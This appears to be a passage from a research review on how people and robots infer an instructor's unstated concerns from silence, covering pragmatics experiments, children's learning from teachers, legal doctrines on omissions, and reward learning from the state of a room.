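The participants also estimated how often the teacher or tutor would mention James's ability if he was good at maths, and if he was not. Harris and colleagues put these estimates into Bayes' rule and compared the resulting predictions with each person's actual rating. The correlation was 0.43, with no adjustable numbers in the model. They call this correlation strong, but the model leaves more than four-fifths of the variation between ratings unexplained. The correlation may also slightly overstate how well the model fits, because participants gave the estimates after their ratings and could have adjusted them to match.

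Hsu, Horng and colleagues (2017), in *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, studied absences that nobody had chosen. Something that fails to appear may be impossible, or it may just not have happened yet. In two experiments, they varied how surprising the absence was. Participants did a task like the computer game Minesweeper, inspecting some locations in an area and judging whether the whole area had been cleared of mines. Their judgments about whether an absence was a coincidence or part of a pattern were consistent with a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence counts for more when it was less expected. In an instruction, a high mention rate makes silence unexpected.

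People also seem to consider why something is missing. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, asked 100 undergraduates to imagine studying the animals on an unexplored island. Everyone saw 20 small birds with "plaxium blood", an invented property. One group was told that the researchers had sampled only small birds, so the absence of lizards was no evidence about whether lizards have plaxium blood. The other group was told that the researchers had kept only animals that tested positive for it. A lizard with plaxium blood could then have appeared in the sample, so the absence of lizards suggests that they do not have it.

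Participants in the second group were less willing to believe that other kinds of animal had plaxium blood. Some people in each group also saw five other animals that lacked it. This made the first group more cautious but had little effect on the second, who had apparently already concluded that other kinds of animal lacked it. A Bayesian model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.84 in one experiment and above 0.9 in the other three. These correlations are much higher than the one for James's reference, partly because they compare the model with averages, in which individual differences cancel out.

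People's judgments still did not fully fit the model. How common each kind of animal or object was should affect how surprising its absence is, but people took this into account only when the differences were extreme and easy to see. The model also allowed for the possibility that the screening had removed small birds without plaxium blood, which people seemed to overlook. Hayes and colleagues warn that outside the laboratory, people may not realise that anything has been filtered out.

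The learner in the errand faces the same difficulty because it needs to know how the instructor decides what to mention. Mazor (2025), in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model*, describes a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, and concludes that the shop has none. The shopper then sniffs a mandarin to check that their nose is working. Smelling it shows that they would have noticed a durian, though it adds no information about the shop's stock. A learner could run a similar check by recalling whether this instructor has pointed out fragile things before. Mazor also reports that in experiments on faint images, people are usually slower and less confident when judging that something is absent than when judging that it is present.

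In the experiments with James, the mines and the birds, the researchers asked a question that drew attention to the missing information. In ordinary life nobody does this, and *Making Absence Visible* (2026) notes that people often overlook what is missing unless something guides them to it. A product review that never mentions the price is informative only to a reader who expected to find it there. The learner can apply Bayes' rule to the jug only after considering that the jug might matter, and the instruction gives the learner no reason to consider it.

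## Which cues tell people which reading is meant?

A learner that has thought of the old jug still needs a prior and a mention rate for it. People seem to estimate both from cues such as what most people want, what else the speaker said and what the speaker knew. A cue can favour the taken-for-granted reading by raising the prior, or the indifference reading by raising the mention rate. Lowering the mention rate only keeps the learner closer to its prior.

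### Concerns that nearly everyone shares

Almost everyone wants their vases whole, which raises the prior probability that a given instructor does too. Instructors also expect the learner to know this, so they are less likely to mention it. Both effects make it more likely that an instructor who doesn't mention vases is taking their importance for granted.

Research on colour words supports the claim about the mention rate. Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, review studies in which people rarely named a colour predictable from the kind of object, such as the yellow of a banana, but often named less predictable colours, such as that of a cup.

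Speakers seldom say that a banana is yellow, and listeners seem to know this. In an experiment that Julie Sedivy published in 2003, people who heard "the yellow banana" found it faster when there was also a green banana in front of them, because the word "yellow" suggested that there was a second banana to rule out. A green cup did not help people find "the yellow cup" faster.

Children also accept that a speaker may leave out what the listener already knows. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz tested 184 children aged four to seven in *Development of Children's Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*. From the age of five, children preferred a teacher who demonstrated everything when the pupil knew nothing about the toy, but preferred a selective teacher when the pupil already knew about it. In a related study, a toy had 20 buttons, only three of which worked. Children preferred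 the teacher who pressed just those three, as long as the pupil already expected most of the buttons to do nothing.

The owner can still misjudge what the learner knows, as with the robot on its first day. In a home where nobody wears shoes indoors, the owner may not think to mention shoes to a removal worker from a place where people keep theirs on.

### How people normally do the task

Suppose the owner says "take that box to the tip", and the old jug is inside the box. Even a careful helper doing this job in the normal way would throw the jug away, so an owner who wanted to keep it would have to say so. The mention rate might then be 0.90, compared with 0.05 when the jug merely stood near the box. With a prior of 0.30, the owner's silence now lowers the probability that the jug matters to 0.04, compared with 0.29 in the earlier case.

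If the learner would endanger the jug only by doing something odd, such as throwing the box across the room, the owner had no reason to think about the jug. The learner can therefore infer very little from silence about the side effects of an unusual method.

This cue can also change the prior, because some requests necessarily involve damage. People accept broken eggs when they order an omelette and a damaged wall when they ask for a hole in it.

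The vase on the shortest path is a less obvious case, and the right reading depends on how the owner expected the box to be fetched. People normally walk around vases, so an owner who pictures a person fetching the box will expect the vase to survive. A robot that always takes the shortest route will break it. If the robot uses its own habits to judge what the owner foresaw, it will wrongly conclude that the owner accepted the damage.

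The case for this cue rests on examples like these and on some legal reasoning, with no direct experimental test behind it.

### Lists and detailed messages

An instructor who says "mind the lamp and the mirror" would be more likely to mention the vase too if it mattered, but only if they meant the list to cover things like the vase.

*Coverage of Information Extraction from Sentences and Paragraphs* (Razniewski, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compares two sentences. A biographical sentence names Barack Obama's children, and most readers conclude that he has no others. Another sentence names children whom Angelina Jolie brought to school. Readers do not conclude that those are all her children, because some could be too young or too old for school.

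The researchers tested whether a program could tell complete lists from partial ones by their wording. They took well-known people and bands from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and collected sentences and paragraphs about them from Wikipedia. They labelled a text complete if it named everything that Wikidata listed for a given relation, such as all of a person's spouses. They replaced names and specific numbers with placeholders so that the program had to learn general patterns. They trained two classifiers, one based on single words and word pairs and the other a neural network.

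For comparison, they tried three crude methods: guessing at random, choosing the longest texts, and choosing the texts with the most names. They scored each method by F1, which combines how many of the texts it marked as complete really were complete with how many of the complete texts it found. A perfect score is 1. These are the scores for paragraphs:

| Relation | Random | Longest | Most names | Word-pair classifier | Neural network |
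|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Spouses | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Band members | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Employers | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| Places of education | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Length and the number of names helped a little in telling whether a list was complete, but wording usually helped much more. "Married twice" suggested a complete list of spouses, and "featuring" followed by "lineup" suggested a complete list of band members. Words such as "surviving" and "addition" suggested an incomplete list of children. A sentence that begins "In addition, a daughter" implies that there are other children it does not name.

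The neural network was not very confident on single sentences. It gave 0.54 to a sentence listing the painter Renoir's three sons with their dates and professions. It gave 0.46 to one saying that a man's daughter and son "are also filmmakers", which was about their profession and left open whether he had other children.

These results show that texts contain usable but far from reliable signs of completeness. Some of the labels were wrong because Wikidata has gaps. The classifiers also predicted whether a list was complete, not whether a reader would take it to be complete. The task is still hard with whole documents, for which *Predicting Document Coverage for Relation Extraction* (Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum, 2022) reported an F1 of at most 0.46.

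The amount of detail in the rest of an instruction should matter for a similar reason. An owner who has spent five minutes explaining which door to use and where to put the box evidently does not mind talking, so adding a clause about the jug would have taken almost no effort. Suppose the owner thinks the learner is 90% sure that the jug matters. In the rational speech act model, with the settings used earlier, cutting the cost of a remark from 3 to zero raises the probability that the owner mentions the jug, if it matters, from 0.09 to 0.68. If the learner's own prior is 0.30, the posterior after silence is then 0.12 instead of 0.28.

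A limit on length has the opposite effect. *An NLP Approach to a Specific Type of Texts* examines car accident reports, in which the writer has only about a paragraph. It argues that writers generally mention something only when the reader could not work it out from shared knowledge. Such reports therefore leave out much that is true and important, as hurried text messages presumably do too.

An unnecessary detail can also hint at something the speaker has left out. *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions* gives the example "Sit by the newly painted table". If there is only one table, the listener doesn't need to hear about the paint to find it, and will probably infer that they shouldn't touch the table. An owner who says "bring me the box next to my grandmother's jug" when there is only one box in the room may be doing the same thing.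 The owner hasn't asked the learner to be careful, but the mention of the grandmother should make the learner think the jug is more likely to matter.

### What the instructor knew and had time to say

An instructor who doesn't know that the jug is in the box can't mention it. If the owner of the box for the tip had an even chance of knowing, the mention rate falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and the posterior after silence rises from 0.04 to 0.19. Silence is also weaker evidence when the instructor knew but had to stop early.

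The best-known evidence for this cue comes from a toy. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, built one from coloured pipes with four hidden functions. It squeaked when a child pulled out a yellow tube, and it also had a light, a pad that played notes and a mirror that reversed the child's face. In the first experiment, 85 children aged four to six each saw one of four introductions:

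- **Taught:** the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works", made the toy squeak twice and let the child play.
- **Interrupted:** she did exactly the same, then said that she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down.
- **Accidental:** she said that she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by accident, acted surprised and did it again.
- **No demonstration:** she only showed the child the toy.

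Every child then heard the same invitation to play and "see if you can figure out how this toy works".

| Introduction | Kinds of action tried | Share of playing time spent on the squeaker | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 4.00 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 5.30 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental | 5.90 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | – | 1.15 |

Children in the taught group explored less and found fewer of the other functions. Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with a model much like the one for the mention rate. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything it does, so a function she does not show probably does not exist. If she has to leave early or has only just found the toy, her silence about the other pipes is uninformative, and the child has as much reason to explore as one who saw no demonstration.

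The comparison between the taught and interrupted groups is the most useful here, because both groups saw the same demonstration and heard the same words up to the interruption. But the statistical test compared the taught group with the other three groups combined, so it gives less certainty about any single pair. In the first minute of play, the interrupted children (3.75 kinds of action) were also closer to the taught children (3.16) than to the accidental group (4.90).

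A later study, *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, narrows the finding. It also used a toy with four functions, and found that teaching reduced discovery only when the instruction came with a demonstration. A teacherly manner alone did not make children assume they had seen everything.

Children also judge a teacher by what the teacher leaves out. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds explored a toy until they had found everything it did. For some children the toy had only a wind-up mechanism, and for others it also had lights, a spinning globe and music. A puppet teacher then showed a puppet pupil only the wind-up mechanism. According to MIT News' *The whole truth*, the children rated the teacher's helpfulness from 1 to 20, and gave much lower ratings if they knew the teacher had left out three functions.

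In a second experiment, the teacher demonstrated one function of a new toy. Six-year-olds who had already caught this teacher leaving things out explored the new toy more widely. They had lowered their estimate of this teacher's mention rate, so they no longer took silence to mean there was nothing else to find. Younger children found such judgments harder. *Order Matters* (Gweon and Asaba, 2018) reports that the 82 four- and five-year-olds in its study gave a lower rating to a teacher who left things out only if they had seen a fully informative teacher first.

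Why the teacher left something out also matters. In *Didn't know, or didn't show?*, Bass, Bonawitz and Gweon (2017) showed preschoolers videos of teachers who explored a toy with four functions and then taught someone how it worked. One teacher had found all four functions but taught only a beep. Another had found only the beep before the pupil walked in, and taught that. The 24 children in the final sample rated the first teacher 7.8 out of 20 on average and the second 11.5, although both gave the pupil the same lesson. In *Not by number alone*, adults who rated teachers in 15 versions of a similar demonstration also took account of what the teacher knew.

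The speaker's knowledge has a similar effect on how adults read sentences. Bergen and Grodner (2012), in *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences*, gave people statements containing "some", which often suggests "not all". Readers' inferences depended on whether the speaker should have known if "all" was true, and the effect appeared immediately. With the toy experiments, this makes the speaker's knowledge the best-supported cue. However, these studies tested what people concluded about facts, such as whether a pipe on a toy does anything or whether "all" is true, rather than what they thought the speaker cared about.

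### When a speaker's choice of words means little

Grodner and Sedivy tested how listeners adjust to a speaker who mentions things whether or not they matter. Their 31 participants wore eye trackers and followed recorded instructions such as "Pick up the tall cup". In some trials, they saw a tall cup, an even taller pitcher, a short cup and an unrelated object. On hearing "tall", a listener could look at either the tall cup or the pitcher. The short cup was a clue that the speaker meant the tall cup, because a speaker would need the word "tall" to distinguish between two cups but not to pick out the only pitcher. Other trials had no short cup, so they lacked this clue.

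Fifteen participants heard a speaker who used adjectives normally. The other 16 learned that their speaker had an impairment that caused "language and social problems". This speaker sometimes used the wrong name for things, such as "hairbrush" for a toothbrush, and sent participants to places that did not exist. The speaker also added a description in 197 of 234 cases where a plain noun would have been enough.

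With the normal speaker, people looked at the tall cup sooner when the short cup was present. With the unreliable speaker, the short cup made no difference. Participants who heard the unreliable speaker had apparently stopped assuming that the speaker had a reason for choosing the adjective. They were still paying attention, since they reacted to the adjective itself as quickly as the other group did. The difference between the groups was statistically reliable across participants but not across the ten sets of objects that differed in size, so it might not hold for other objects.

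Later work supports this result. *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability* reports a replication and a second experiment in which the effect appeared even though nobody had told the listeners anything about the speaker. Ryskin and colleagues (2019) also found that listeners could learn from the speaker's behaviour alone, though they needed enough exposure to it, according to *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*.

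These experiments tested only how people interpret words that the speaker included, but the formula for silence suggests a prediction about omissions. If an instructor is as likely to mention a feature that doesn't matter as one that does, silence leaves the prior odds unchanged. When a rambling owner says nothing about the jug, the learner should therefore treat the omission as an accident, just as it would treat a mention.

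### Did anyone ask what matters?

Someone who says "bring me the box" is trying to get a box and has no particular reason to describe anything else. But if an owner is asked "What should I be careful with in this room?", they would be much more likely to mention the jug if they cared about it. Not mentioning it is therefore better evidence of indifference in the answer than in the order.

The learner can also draw conclusions from an omission only if the question covered the omitted feature. If the learner asks "What's breakable in here?", the answer will not show whether the owner minds muddy footprints on the carpet. Even when asked directly about their concerns, most people would not mention the most obvious ones, such as not wanting the house burned down.

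The second experiment by Bonawitz and colleagues, which used the same toy with 64 preschoolers, gives indirect support for this distinction. In one condition the experimenter taught the child directly, as before. In another she walked to a table about two metres away, said to herself "I like to make my toy squeak", and made it squeak twice. Children who saw her enjoy the toy then found an average of 1.00 of its other three functions, compared with 0.50 for children she taught. She pulled the same tube in both conditions, but only the taught children had reason to think she was trying to explain the toy. An instructor who wants a box is more like the experimenter amusing herself than the experimenter teaching.

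The other two conditions tested overheard teaching. Children who watched the experimenter teach another child found an average of 0.75 of the other functions, while those who watched her teach their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children expect another child to know about as much as they do, so a lesson that is complete for that child should also be complete for them. A lesson for an adult may leave out what adults already know or would not find interesting. The children may also have paid less attention to the lesson for their parent, but they were just as likely to learn about the squeaker from it.

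The analysis grouped direct teaching with the overheard child's lesson and compared them with the other two conditions, so it did not separately test whether teaching differs from private enjoyment. The finding about overheard lessons matters for a learner that relies on instructions written for someone else. For example, the owner's notes for a cleaner who had worked there for ten years may omit the jug because the cleaner already knew about it.

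### How the law treats silence

Courts often have to decide how to interpret an omission from a statute or contract, and they have a doctrine for each reading.

The Latin maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius* means that expressing one thing excludes another. If a rule bans cars, lorries and motorcycles from a bridge, a court may conclude that it permits bicycles. This is close to the indifference reading, and judges have long been wary of it. In the English case *Colquhoun v Brooks* (1888), Lord Justice Lopes called the maxim a valuable servant but a dangerous master, because an omission may be an accident. The US Supreme Court held in *Barnhart v Peabody Coal* (2003) that the maxim applies only when the listed items belong to an "associated group or series", which plays the same role as a contrast set by making the omission look deliberate.

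*Reading Law* (2012), Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner's guide to interpreting legal texts, gives an example where the maxim fails. A restaurant sign that bans dogs doesn't mean that monkeys or baby elephants are allowed. The sign mentions dogs because they are the animals customers are most likely to bring. As with the box for the tip, what people normally do determines what an instructor needs to mention.

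The opposite doctrine lets a court add terms to a contract because they are too obvious to need stating. In *Shirlaw v Southern Foundries* (1939), a company had appointed a managing director for ten years. After a takeover, the new owners changed the company's rules and removed him from the board, which also ended his job as managing director. The contract did not expressly forbid this, but the English Court of Appeal decided that the company had implicitly promised not to do it.

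Lord Justice MacKinnon proposed a test for whether an unwritten term is part of a contract. The term is implied if, had an officious bystander suggested writing it down during the negotiations, both sides "would testily suppress him with a common 'Oh, of course!'"

The test separates the features of the errand quite well. A bystander who asks "Without breaking the vase?" will get an irritated "Of course", while one who asks "A red box?" will be told that any box will do. But the learner has to imagine the instructor's reply, and it can't predict that reply for the jug.

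In *Marks and Spencer v BNP Paribas* (2015), the UK Supreme Court restated the law on when a contract includes a term it doesn't mention. Marks and Spencer had ended a lease in January 2012 after paying rent until late March, and wanted a refund for the remaining period. The lease did not mention a refund, and the court refused to imply one. Lord Neuberger, who gave the main judgment, held that an implied term must be either so obvious that it goes without saying or necessary for the contract to work as a business arrangement. It is not enough that the term would be fair, or that the parties would have agreed to it if someone had suggested it. He based the test on reasonable people in the parties' position, so no one has to prove what the actual parties were thinking.

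Several cues support the same reading in that case. Lawyers had drafted a long, careful lease, and the law was already well settled that a tenant does not automatically get back rent paid in advance. Both sides therefore had good reason to mention a refund if they intended one. No lawyer drafts a householder's request for a box, so it would be a mistake to read an omission in the vase example as strictly.

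In *Biden v Nebraska* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down a plan to cancel student debt. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, imagined a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and says "Make sure the kids have fun". The babysitter takes the children to an out-of-town amusement park and spends a night in a hotel. The parent had set no limit, but Barrett thought a reasonable babysitter would have understood the instruction to cover ice cream or a film, and that a parent who wanted to allow such a trip would have said so more clearly.

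She added that context could change this. The parent might have left amusement park tickets on the counter or mentioned a budget of $2,000, or the babysitter might be a grandparent. Each of these facts makes it less likely that the parent would object, so they work mainly by changing the prior.

Barrett presented her example as common sense. In *Major Questions, Common Sense?* (2024), Kevin Tobia, Daniel Walters and Brian Slocum asked ordinary Americans about it and concluded that the answers undermined her argument. A learner that relies on what seems obvious to one careful reader may therefore misjudge what most people would take for granted.

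Tobia, Slocum and Victoria Nourse had already run a much larger survey for *Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (2022). They asked 4,500 people in the United States and a sample of law students to apply rules to hypothetical cases. The cases corresponded to the principles that courts use to interpret wording, including those for lists. Many answers showed what the researchers call an intuitive anti-literalism. For example, people tended to read words such as "all" and "any" as limited to the things the rule was plausibly about.

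A reader like this would not take "cars, lorries and other vehicles" to include a pushchair, and would ask what a list was for before deciding whether an omission meant anything. The survey is useful here because rules, like instructions, tell people what to do. But the participants were interpreting formal rules from the outside and did not have to carry out a request from someone they knew.

### How good is the evidence for each cue?

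Sedivy's work on predictable colours and the research on unreliable speakers both used spoken instructions, but measured how listeners responded to words the speaker had included. The experiments on omissions mostly used toys, and the classifier used encyclopedia articles. Applying any of these cues to an unmentioned feature of a request therefore takes some extrapolation. The strength ratings in the table are judgments about the cues themselves and don't account for that extrapolation.

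| Cue | What it changes | Reading it favours | Strength of evidence | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone shares the concern | Raises the prior and lowers the mention rate | Taken for granted | Fairly strong | Spoken instructions (words included), statements and toys |
| The normal way of doing the task endangers the feature | Raises the mention rate and sometimes lowers the prior | Indifference | Weak; examples and legal reasoning | No direct test |
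| The instructor listed similar features | Raises the mention rate | Indifference, if the list was meant to be complete | Moderate | Encyclopedia text and written rules |
| The rest of the message is detailed | Raises the mention rate | Indifference, unless an odd detail hints at the feature | Weak | Encyclopedia text (length only) |
| The instructor knew of the feature and was free to finish | Raises the mention rate | Indifference; otherwise silence says little | Strong | Toys and statements |
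| The speaker mentions things whether or not they matter | Makes mentions equally likely either way | Neither | Moderate; replicated | Spoken instructions (words included) |
| Someone asked the instructor what matters | Raises the mention rate | Indifference, within the scope of the question | Weak; indirect | Toys |

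## Can the surroundings show what the instructor took for granted?

These cues help the learner interpret the instructor's words, but a household robot on its first day may still not know that people want their vases intact. It could infer this from the state of the room. If the owner has walked around the room for months and the vase is still standing, the owner has probably been taking care not to knock it over.

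In their 2019 paper about Alice and the purple door, Shah and colleagues proposed that a robot can learn what people want from the state in which it finds a room, because people have already shaped the places they live in to suit themselves. The state of the room can show that an unmentioned feature is more likely to matter, which the instructor's silence rarely does.

After the owner didn't mention the old jug, the learner put the probability that it matters at 0.29. Suppose an owner who didn't care about the jug would have broken it or thrown it out by now with probability 0.8, while an owner who cared would certainly still have it. The jug is then five times as likely to survive if it matters as if it doesn't, so its survival raises the probability that it matters to 0.67. But if the jug is in an attic that nobody enters, both kinds of owner would still have it, and the probability stays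 at 0.29.

### Working backwards from the room

Shah and colleagues' method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that Alice, who used the room before the robot arrived, acted roughly in line with a reward function whose weights the robot doesn't know. Under this assumption, she chose almost at random between actions that would bring her about the same total reward, but nearly always took an action that was much better than the others. The probability that she took an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is the total reward she could expect after taking it.

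The robot then considers every past that could have produced the room as it is now. For a given set of weights, it works out how likely each past is and adds up the results:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ [ p(s₋T) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ]

- s₀ is the state of the room when the robot arrives, and sₜ is its state at an earlier time t.
- θ is the list of weights in Alice's reward function.
- T is the number of time steps for which Alice has been acting, so s₋T is the state she started from, and p(s₋T) is the probability of that state.
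- aₜ is what Alice did at time t, and π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that she would do it in state sₜ if her weights were θ.
- P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that her action would turn state sₜ into state sₜ₊₁, for example that walking into a vase would break it.
- Π multiplies the last two probabilities together over every step from −T to −1, and Σ adds up all the pasts that end in s₀.

The total is the probability of finding the room like this if Alice's weights were θ. The robot searches for the weights that make this probability highest. It starts with a guess and calculates which change to the weights would make each possible past more likely. It then averages these changes, counting the more probable pasts more heavily, adjusts the weights by the average, and repeats.

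Finally, the robot combines the inferred weights with the stated ones:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

Here θ_spec contains the stated weights, and λ sets how much they count. The stated weight on broken vases is zero, so the robot acts on the inferred weight. In effect, the method treats the zero as a missing value and infers it from the state of the room.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice had only two routes. The short one breaks the vase but otherwise scores one point higher than the detour. If a broken vase has a weight of zero, she takes the detour with probability 0.27. If the weight is −3, she takes it with probability 0.88. The robot finds the vase intact, so she must have taken the detour, which a weight of −3 explains better than zero.

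A weight of −10 would fit even better, and the room in this example sets no lower limit on the weight. Shah and colleagues kept the weights finite by using a prior that favours values near zero. The intact vase therefore determines the sign of the weight, but the size of the weight depends partly on the prior.

### Two carpets

The room with the vase also has carpets. Alice may have walked on them or around them, but her feet leave no marks in this model, so the room would look much the same either way. Changing the weight on carpets makes some possible pasts more likely and others less likely, but has little effect on the total probability of the room's current state. The carpets should therefore get little weight.

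When the robot was given Alice's exact starting position, it mistakenly gave carpets a small positive weight, because most of her possible paths to the door happened to cross one. When it treated every starting state as equally likely, its calculation included many paths that avoided the carpets, and the weight fell almost to zero.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, reach the opposite conclusion about a different carpet. Their robot can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet shows no wear, so people must have been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

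The difference is that this carpet would show footprints. An untouched carpet is evidence that people cared about it only if people who didn't care would have left marks. It may also simply be new. A worn track would be evidence of indifference, as long as people had another way to go.

Jeon and colleagues treat the state of a room as a choice from all the states people could have left it in. This set of states resembles the contrast set of a sentence and has the same weakness. They warn that a robot may assume the wrong set of options when nobody has shown the person an explicit one.

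### The five test rooms

Shah and colleagues tried the method in five small grids, where a robot moves from square to square. They compared a robot using the method with one that followed only the stated reward and two that were also penalized for side effects. One was penalized for any change in the room's features, and the other for making states of the room harder to reach. In these tests, the robot using the method knew where Alice had started.

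| Room | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Learning from the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Apples to collect | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Batteries, stated reward includes the train | Passes | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes if the penalty is small | Passes |
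| Batteries, stated reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The toy train moves along a track by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoided all change broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The robot that learned from the room gave no weight to the train's position, because the train moves regardless of what Alice wants, but it gave a negative weight to a broken train.

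In the apple room, the stated reward is zero for everything. The basket was empty when Alice started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. The robot infers that she wants apples in the basket and picks more.

### A side effect that Alice wanted

Alice began with two batteries in the battery room. When the robot arrives, one is gone and the toy train is running. The train will stop after ten steps unless it gets a new battery, and no more batteries will appear. In the harder version of the test, the stated reward includes only the purple door, although Alice also wants the train to keep running.

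Using up the last battery is a permanent side effect, so both penalties discourage it, and the robots with those penalties let the train stop. The robot that learned from the room took account of the battery Alice had already used, so it delivered the other one to the train and spent the rest of its time at the door. A robot can't work this out from a rule against side effects, because the rule doesn't cover why the room is the way it is.

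The robot also wrongly inferred that the person disliked batteries. A missing battery and a running train fit that dislike almost as well as they fit a wish to keep the train going, so the method gave batteries a negative weight. This did no harm in the test, because putting the battery in the train satisfied both preferences. In a real house, that weight would give a robot a reason to throw away the spare batteries.

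Shah and colleagues were unsure whether robots should take on tasks in this way, because a robot might carry out a task it had inferred instead of the one its owner had asked for. An owner who wants a box may be glad that the robot kept the train running on the way, but not that it stopped to pick apples.

The inferred weights can also include Alice's own errand, such as walking to a black door. They usually favour leaving the room as it is, even though she wants the robot to change something. Shah and colleagues suggested separating her errand from the conditions she always observes, such as not breaking vases, but left this for later work.

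### A vase that nobody went near

In the last room, Alice started in the bottom left corner, and the vase was far from her shortest path but on the robot's path. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the method gave broken vases a weight close to zero and the robot walked through the vase.

This is a serious failure for a method meant to distinguish unimportant features from those too obvious to mention. The prior favours weights near zero, so when the room contains no evidence about a feature, the robot acts as if the feature didn't matter. That happened to be right for the carpets but wrong for the vase.

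Shah and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the whole range of plausible weights. This could distinguish a weight that is probably zero from one that could be almost anything. But it was slower and noisier in early experiments, and they did not test it further.

When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it spared the vase because it considered the possibility that she had set out from the purple door, from where the shortest route to the black door would have broken the vase. Shah and colleagues note that it is counterintuitive for uncertainty to improve the result. The solution is fragile because it relies on journeys that Alice never made, and better information about her movements would have led the robot to break the vase.

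Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, tested a newer version of the method in the same five rooms. This time they counted learning nothing about the distant vase as the correct result. That is a fair way to judge the inference, but the robot must still decide whether to walk through the vase.

A better algorithm could not recover the missing information from the room alone. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves the general case. If two possible worlds produce the same record but call for different actions, any procedure that uses only the record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A longer record of the same kind doesn't help. An owner who treasures the distant vase and one who has forgotten it could leave identical rooms, so the robot would need other evidence, such as a reliable statement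 from the owner, to tell the two cases apart.

### What the robot must already know

Shah and colleagues described their assumptions as unrealistic. One is that the robot knows exactly how the room responds to every action. Without that knowledge, it would struggle to tell whether Alice had kept the vase intact or the vase would have survived anyway.

The designers also wrote the list of features by hand. The list includes the number of broken vases, so they had already thought of vases, which is much of what the forgetful instructor failed to do. The robot can learn that a listed feature matters, but it can learn nothing about the old jug if the jug isn't on the list.

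Alice must also have been acting in the room already, so the robot can't learn her preferences from a newly built house or a vase that arrived this morning. The robot needs a rough idea of how long she has been there. If its estimate is too short, it remains unsure what she wants. If its estimate is too long, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence of care, but it underestimates how much she wants tasks done. For example, if it assumes she took 100 steps to pick only two apples, it will infer that she isn't very interested in apples.

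The method misses anything people value but did not bring about, even in a house they have lived in for years. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. Lindner and colleagues add that a messy room may belong to someone too busy to clean it, and that several people usually shape a place together, each limited by what the others do.

The method also assumes that Alice is fairly good at getting what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods and shows that guarantees are impossible in other cases. But its observer watches the person act, while Alice's robot sees only the result.

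Another difficulty is how to balance the stated and inferred weights. In their version of the tests, Lindner and colleagues first gave the inferred weights no influence, then increased their influence until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew the stated reward would lead to bad behaviour. A robot in a real home would not know whether its instructions had left out anything important.

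### From grids to household objects

Adding up every possible past is feasible in a small grid but not in a house. Lindner and colleagues trained models to estimate which action and earlier state led to the present state. Their method uses these models to simulate a sample of pasts backwards, then simulates forwards from where those pasts began, using its current weights. If the vase breaks in the forward simulation but is intact in the backward one, the method lowers the weight on broken vases.

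This version behaved like the original in all five rooms when it used the hand-made features. The researchers then let it learn its own features in a physics simulator. They gave it one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, including the speeds of its joints, and it learned to balance in a similar way, though it sometimes fell over.

Simulating the past did not always help. In a test of running backwards, also from a single moment, the method scored 5,730, while a simpler one that rewarded any resemblance to the observed state scored 12,443. Lindner and colleagues also found that errors built up when they simulated more than about ten steps back. Ten steps is far too few to cover the years an heirloom has stood in a kitchen. These experiments tested whether the method could copy a skill, not whether it could find a concern that an instruction had left out.

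People also infer the past from a single picture. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, modelled how viewers guess which of three gems a figure in a grid is heading for when they can't see where it came from. Their model adds up possible paths, tracing them backwards from the figure's position. It needed 10 sampled paths per goal, while an earlier model needed more than 300,000, and its predictions matched people's judgments in three studies. But the viewers had an easier problem than Alice's robot because they could see someone in the middle of a task.

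Research on robots that tidy has tested what a program can learn from how people arrange their belongings. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 people to arrange household objects in simulated fridges, cabinets and shelves. Programs then predicted where each person would put further objects. A program given only the current arrangement chose the right place 37% of the time. The best program was also given the person's earlier arrangements and was right 59% of the time.

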